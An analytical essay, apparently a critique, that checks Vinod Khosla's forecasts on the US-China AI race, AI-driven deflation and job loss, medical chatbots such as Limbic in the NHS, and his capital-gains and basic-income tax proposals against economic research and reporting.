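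Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right" within hours, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed, writing, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Khosla owned part of OpenAI, whose chief executive now rejected the simplest version of Khosla's argument.

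Amodei accepts most of Khosla's premises, including that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He does not propose stopping AI development, and he thinks American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. The size of that lead is therefore crucial. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind, held back by a shortage of computing power. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

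Khosla's defenders can make a strong case from these figures. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but a lead of several months doesn't provide that much time. America would need either a bigger lead or China's cooperation, and Amodei wants both. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic had argued in May that tighter controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be about enough.

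But the controls that make a slowdown less risky also make China less likely to join it. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while America restricts China's computing power. The Chinese foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering", and a state newspaper called his essay a "Cold War playbook".

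A slowdown in America might also slow China somewhat. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. China called the accusation groundless and said many companies use the technique. If the agencies are right, each American advance also helps China, so racing ahead widens the gap by less than Khosla expects.

Other executives favored speed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, said "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Trump dismissed calls for one, saying "whoever wins AI, wins."

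Talks with China nevertheless made some progress. Around Xi's visit to America in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded the move in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America didn't find this in any written statement from the talks. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it doesn't limit what either country builds, so Khosla's doubts about treaties haven't really been tested yet.

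### Technology executives or Xi Jinping

If the West races, a few companies will gain enormous power. Khosla accepts that this is "certainly concerning" but asks why anyone should be more comfortable with Xi. He argues that executives own only small stakes in their companies and depend on shareholders, boards and customers, whereas Xi can suppress dissent.

The comparison is partly fair, since an unhappy customer can leave a company far more easily than a Chinese citizen can remove Xi. But Khosla overstates the checks on executives. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta through special shares. OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman in 2023, and Khosla attacked the directors who had tried to use the control he now cites as a safeguard.

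He also leaves out a third possibility, that elected governments could restrain the executives. Karpf (2026) argues for this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei, and sees Amodei's warnings as a reason to stop entrusting him with so much power. The American government has so far preferred to intervene less. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of an accord that Trump reached with technology companies on 29 September: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

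In November Amodei went further and outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Khosla's essay accepts eventual regulation, but "no regulation before its time". He doesn't say how anyone would know when that time had come.

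## The forecasts of near-free expertise, job loss and deflation

Khosla wants the West to hurry partly because he expects AI to make most people much better off. He reasons that when software can give expert advice and robots can do manual work, the cost of both will fall towards the cost of computing and machinery. In The Wall Street Journal's *AI Will Drive Broad Deflation, Silicon Valley Pioneer Vinod Khosla Says*, he predicts that this will lower the price of healthcare, education and other services. He also expects the owners of companies and machines to gain at workers' expense. Many people could then be unable to afford even cheap goods, so he thinks the state will have to redistribute money, perhaps through a universal basic income (UBI).

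How far prices fall depends on who keeps the savings. A company that replaces a $60,000 employee with $5,000 of software saves $55,000 a year, which it can use to lower prices or keep as profit. Strong competition would force it to pass most of that on to customers. If a few companies dominated the market, most of it would go to shareholders and prices would hardly move. Khosla expects both very low prices and a big shift of income to capital. Some of each is possible, but savings kept as profit can't also lower prices.

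### What "80% of 80%" means

Khosla predicts that AI will be able to do 80 per cent of the work in 80 per cent of jobs. That is 64 per cent of all work (0.8 × 0.8) if every job involves the same amount of work.

If AI does four-fifths of an accountant's work, one accountant can do what five did before. The other four lose their jobs only if clients don't want more accounting, so the forecast does not mean that 64 per cent of jobs disappear. Khosla also distinguishes what AI can do from what each country will allow. For the first decade, he expects professionals to supervise AI "interns" and produce two to five times as much.

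Khosla has brought forward his forecast of when AI will be able to do most jobs by almost 20 years, from about 2049 in the longer text on the Khosla Ventures website to around 2030 in his 2025 slides. Both forecasts concern what AI can do, so the dates are comparable. He told Fortune in March 2026 that AI would be able to do "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs" from about 2030. Those two figures are consistent only if he meant 80 per cent of 80 per cent, which is 64 per cent.

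His advice to governments changed too. In 2024 he recommended small policy changes over the next decade and warned against drastic national measures. By 2026 he wanted a new tax system ready by about 2030.

### If medical expertise cost 90 per cent less

Khosla uses American doctors to illustrate the effect on jobs. He assumes that a million of them earn $300,000 to $400,000 each, or about $350 billion in total, and that AI cuts the cost of their expertise by 90 per cent. If patients used the same amount of care, spending would fall to $35 billion. It would stay at $350 billion only if patients used ten times as much.

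Economists measure this response as the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 per cent price cut raises use by about 0.5 per cent. A 90 per cent cut roughly triples use, and spending falls to about $110 billion. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned American families to different insurance plans in the 1970s, found an elasticity of about 0.2. With that elasticity, a 90 per cent price cut raises use by about 60 per cent, and spending falls to about $55 billion.

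Khosla doesn't claim to know which figure is right. He expects people to use more preventive and mental health care as it gets cheaper, but he doesn't expect people to break more legs or companies to order ten times as many audits.

If patients and insurers spend less on doctors, they can spend more on other things. Earlier inventions created new jobs in this way as they destroyed old ones. Khosla answers that AI may be able to do the new jobs as well.

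### Faster growth and falling GDP

Khosla writes that if growth rises to 5 per cent a year, GDP per head could reach about a million dollars in 50 years. Starting from about $86,000, the American figure for 2024, the arithmetic works:

| Annual growth per head | GDP per head after 50 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | $231,000 |
| 4% | $611,000 |
| 5% | $986,000 |
| 6% | $1,584,000 |

Khosla's 5 per cent is growth in total GDP, however, so population growth would lower the figure per head. If the population grew by 0.4 per cent a year, GDP per head would reach about $808,000.

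He also writes that GDP could fall while people consume more. This is compatible with the earlier forecast if that one refers to real GDP, which removes price changes, and this one to nominal GDP, which uses current prices. If real output grew by 5 per cent a year while prices fell by 7 per cent a year, after ten years people would have 63 per cent more goods and services, but nominal GDP would be 21 per cent lower.

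Khosla overstates his case when he calls GDP a poor measure of growth in a deflationary economy, because economists usually measure growth with real GDP, which adjusts for price changes. His point about free services is stronger. If a free chatbot replaces a $200 consultation, the statistics may record the loss of the consultation but not the service that replaced it.

### Would prices really fall?

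In the March interview, Khosla predicted that by 2040 an income of $30,000, and maybe even $10,000, would buy much more than $100,000 does now. Prices would have to fall by at least 8 per cent a year for $30,000 to buy that much, and by 15 per cent a year for $10,000 to do so. American consumer prices fell by less than 7 per cent a year in the worst years of the Great Depression, from 1929 to 1933.

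Housing costs alone could make the forecast wrong. A household that spends a third of $100,000 on housing spends about $33,000, so unless housing became cheaper, $30,000 would not buy the same life even if everything else were free. Khosla admitted in the interview that housing was among "the hardest" problems.

Cheaper AI services would lower some prices, but deflation is a fall in the general price level, which central banks try to prevent. If AI pushed inflation below the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent target, the Fed could cut interest rates or buy bonds to increase spending and raise other prices. Khosla compares AI with China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, which made many imported goods cheaper. American consumer prices as a whole still rose by more than 2 per cent a year between 2001 and 2007.

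Khosla doubts that monetary policy will be strong enough to counter deflation, comparing AI to a tsunami rather than a wave. Japan's experience gives him some support, because its central bank cut interest rates to zero and still struggled with falling prices for years. But Japanese prices rarely fell by more than about 1 per cent a year. A government could also pay for a UBI partly with newly created money, which would push prices up.

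Governments would have a strong reason to do so, because deflation makes debts harder to repay. If someone owes $300,000 on a mortgage and prices fall by 70 per cent, repaying it means giving up what a million dollars buys today, possibly on a much lower salary. The essay doesn't discuss this.

Prices can also fall because people have lost their incomes. *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Khosla's forecast with a scenario that Citrini Research published in February 2026. Citrini imagined unemployment of 10.2 per cent in 2028 and a 38 per cent fall in the stock market, because the machines that replace workers don't buy consumer goods. Citadel Securities replied that productivity gains have historically raised output and real incomes, and that demand for software engineers had grown by 11 per cent in a year.

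Citadel was responding to Citrini. Khosla agrees with Citrini more than his optimism suggests, because he expects cheap goods to raise consumption only "if mechanisms like universal basic income (UBI) are adopted".

### What researchers expect

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, expects far smaller gains. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published four months before Khosla's essay, he estimated that companies would profitably automate about 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years, saving about 15 per cent of those tasks' total costs. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over the whole decade. The version published in a journal in 2025 has much the same result.

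Acemoglu relied on studies of AI from 2023 or earlier, and current systems can do far more work on their own. But his formula still shows what Khosla has to assume. If AI does 64 per cent of tasks and cuts their labour costs by 90 per cent, the formula gives a gain of about a third, though this is only a rough guide because the formula suits small changes better. Spread over 25 years, that gain adds a little over one percentage point to annual growth. Khosla's forecast of a rise from 2 per cent to 5 therefore also requires much more investment, or AI that speeds up invention itself.

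*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models an economy in which AI gradually learns more complex tasks. If there is always harder work that only people can do, wages may rise forever. If AI eventually does everything people can do, wages collapse even as output grows. Wages can start falling before then if automation outpaces investment in the machines and buildings that make workers productive. The model supports Khosla's claim that new jobs may not appear as they have in the past.

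The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI will take decades, even if its abilities improve quickly, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Khosla conceded in 2024 that adoption could be "substantially slower" than the technology.

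These researchers were not responding to Khosla. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts today's 5-year-olds won't ever need to get*, compared his forecasts with a survey of thousands of executives, who were not responding to him either. Ninety per cent said AI had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent through 2029, which implies slightly less work for people. Executives may be poor judges of a technology that is changing this fast, but they will decide how quickly their companies adopt it.

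### Early evidence on prices, software and robots

American consumer prices rose 2.7 per cent in the year to December 2025, when unemployment was 4.4 per cent. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs raised its inflation forecast after a surge in oil prices. That month Rogelberg quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, who saw no sign of AI in figures for employment, productivity or inflation. Productivity did grow at annual rates above 4 per cent in two quarters of 2025, but quarterly figures are erratic and don't show how much AI contributed.

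AI has made some goods more expensive. Data centres have bought so many memory chips that supplies are short, and the research company IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 per cent in 2026, according to Android Authority. Khosla did warn that physical resources might adjust more slowly than labour. New memory factories may eventually end the shortage.

He was right that people would soon be able to program in ordinary language. Whether this has created "nearly a billion programmers", as he predicted, depends on who counts as a programmer. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise to match. Easier coding has evidently not removed the other work of making software people want, such as choosing what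 to build and testing it.

Khosla forecast a million two-legged robots in ten years and a billion in 25. Rogelberg reported the billion as a forecast for the next decade, but the essay gives 25 years. The research company Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Shipments would have to grow by about 42 per cent a year to total a million by the end of 2034, assuming no robots wore out. That is plausible for a young industry. The number of robots would then have to grow by 58 per cent a year for 15 years to reach a billion, which is much harder at that scale.

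### AI doctors

According to Fortune (2026), Khosla said in March 2026 that within "two, three years" America could offer the whole world a free AI doctor with more expertise than any human doctor. Anyone with a phone can already get medical advice for almost nothing, since several companies offer free chatbots.

Whether people benefit from medical chatbots depends on how they use them. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone diagnosed written cases much better than doctors did, but doctors who could consult it did hardly better than those who couldn't. In a 2025 study, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in less than 35 per cent. Participants often left out important details or misread the answers, though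 newer models might ask better questions.

The results were better when AI supported trained staff. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied almost 40,000 visits. Clinicians with an AI tool that checked their work made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. This is closer to the kind of medicine Khosla has in mind for poor countries, though OpenAI had an interest in the outcome.

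Medical care hasn't become cheap even though advice has, and American prices for it rose by about 3 per cent in 2025. Patients also need scans, drugs and operations, and Khosla excludes procedures such as heart surgery from his forecast.

### The NHS claim

Khosla's most specific evidence for near-free healthcare comes from Britain. He writes, without naming the product or citing a source, that the first large language model approved there handles intake in 40 per cent of NHS mental health clinics, with "superior outcomes".

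Khosla almost certainly means Limbic Access, a chatbot that helps patients refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, a service for anxiety and depression. In spring 2024, Duke's newsletter *Up and to the right* reported that 40 per cent of the service's providers used the chatbot. *London-based Limbic raises $14m Series A for its AI chatbot therapist* (Nowshin, 2024) put the figure at 33 per cent that March. Neither figure covers NHS mental health clinics in general, which also treat conditions such as psychosis.

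Khosla had a financial interest in the product. In March 2024, Limbic announced that Khosla Ventures had led its $14 million funding round and quoted him praising the company. He doesn't mention the investment when he makes the claim in his essay six months later.

The "superior outcomes" probably come from *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023), which compared 21,568 patients who used the chatbot with 43,294 who entered the same nine services by telephone, web form or other routes. Chatbot users waited less, dropped out less often and recovered more often.

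These results are encouraging but don't prove that the chatbot caused the improvement. Patients chose their own route, and people who choose a chatbot may differ from those who telephone. The researchers, several of whom worked for Limbic, adjusted for severity but had no demographic data on the comparison group. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, a second study by company researchers Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, examined whether the chatbot brought in more patients from minority groups. According to Wigmore, Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing who did not work on the study, wanted more research on whether better access leads to good treatment.

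Khosla also exaggerates what the tool does. It gathers information before a human clinician assesses the patient, and only a third of patients in the 2023 study used it. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* describes it as using machine learning, but doesn't call it a large language model. Limbic has another product that used a large language model, GPT-4, to support patients between therapy sessions. Khosla may have combined the two products.

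This evidence falls well short of supporting "near free mental health care". Rollwage and colleagues write that Talking Therapies services spend up to 25 per cent of their budgets on assessments. Even if AI made every assessment free, at least three-quarters of the cost would remain.

### Taxes and basic income

Khosla's essay treats UBI as a likely answer to job loss but gives no amount. In 2026 he began to explain where the money might come from. In February, according to TechSpot, he proposed taxing capital gains, the profits from selling shares and other assets, at the same rates as wages. That would pay for exempting about 125 million people from income tax. In March he specified that people earning less than $100,000 should pay no federal income tax from 2030.

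He changed the plan again in June, in a Financial Times article reprinted in Kritik Bakis' *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026). The capital gains tax would raise about $400 billion a year, which would first go to workers who lost income because of AI. Anything left would go toward refunding the income tax of 75 million people earning less than $75,000, which would cost about $75 billion, or an average of $1,000 each. After 2030 he would add a 20 per cent tax on AI computing and on revenue from robots that replace workers. He also wants a national fund that owns shares in AI companies.

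The $400 billion looks optimistic. *Vinod Khosla thinks future presidential candidates should run on removing income tax* (Gioino, 2026) cites research showing that Americans reported less than a fifth of their capital gains since 1954 as realised gains on tax returns. Owners can avoid the tax by not selling, and when they die their heirs owe nothing on the earlier gains. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, estimated in 2021 that almost doubling the top capital gains rate for people earning over $1 million would lose revenue unless Congress also ended that exemption for heirs. Khosla would also close some loopholes, such as untaxed borrowing against unsold shares.

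In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) name Khosla among those whose tax ideas they reject, though they don't discuss his essay. They write for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low rates and broad tax bases. They think the evidence of mass job loss is too speculative to justify changing the tax system, and that a tax on AI computing would discourage its use. They also point out that few people used an American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, partly because it was hard to prove why someone had lost a job. Khosla's plan to compensate people affected by AI would face the same problem, so Bunn and Muresiano would improve ordinary unemployment insurance instead.

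Khosla thinks the taxes he proposes could raise almost $1 trillion a year by the late 2030s. Split among about 270 million American adults, that would be $3,700 each, less than a quarter of the current poverty line for a single person. If prices had fallen by 90%, it would buy what $37,000 buys today. But deflation on that scale would also shrink the dollar value of the incomes and profits he plans to tax.
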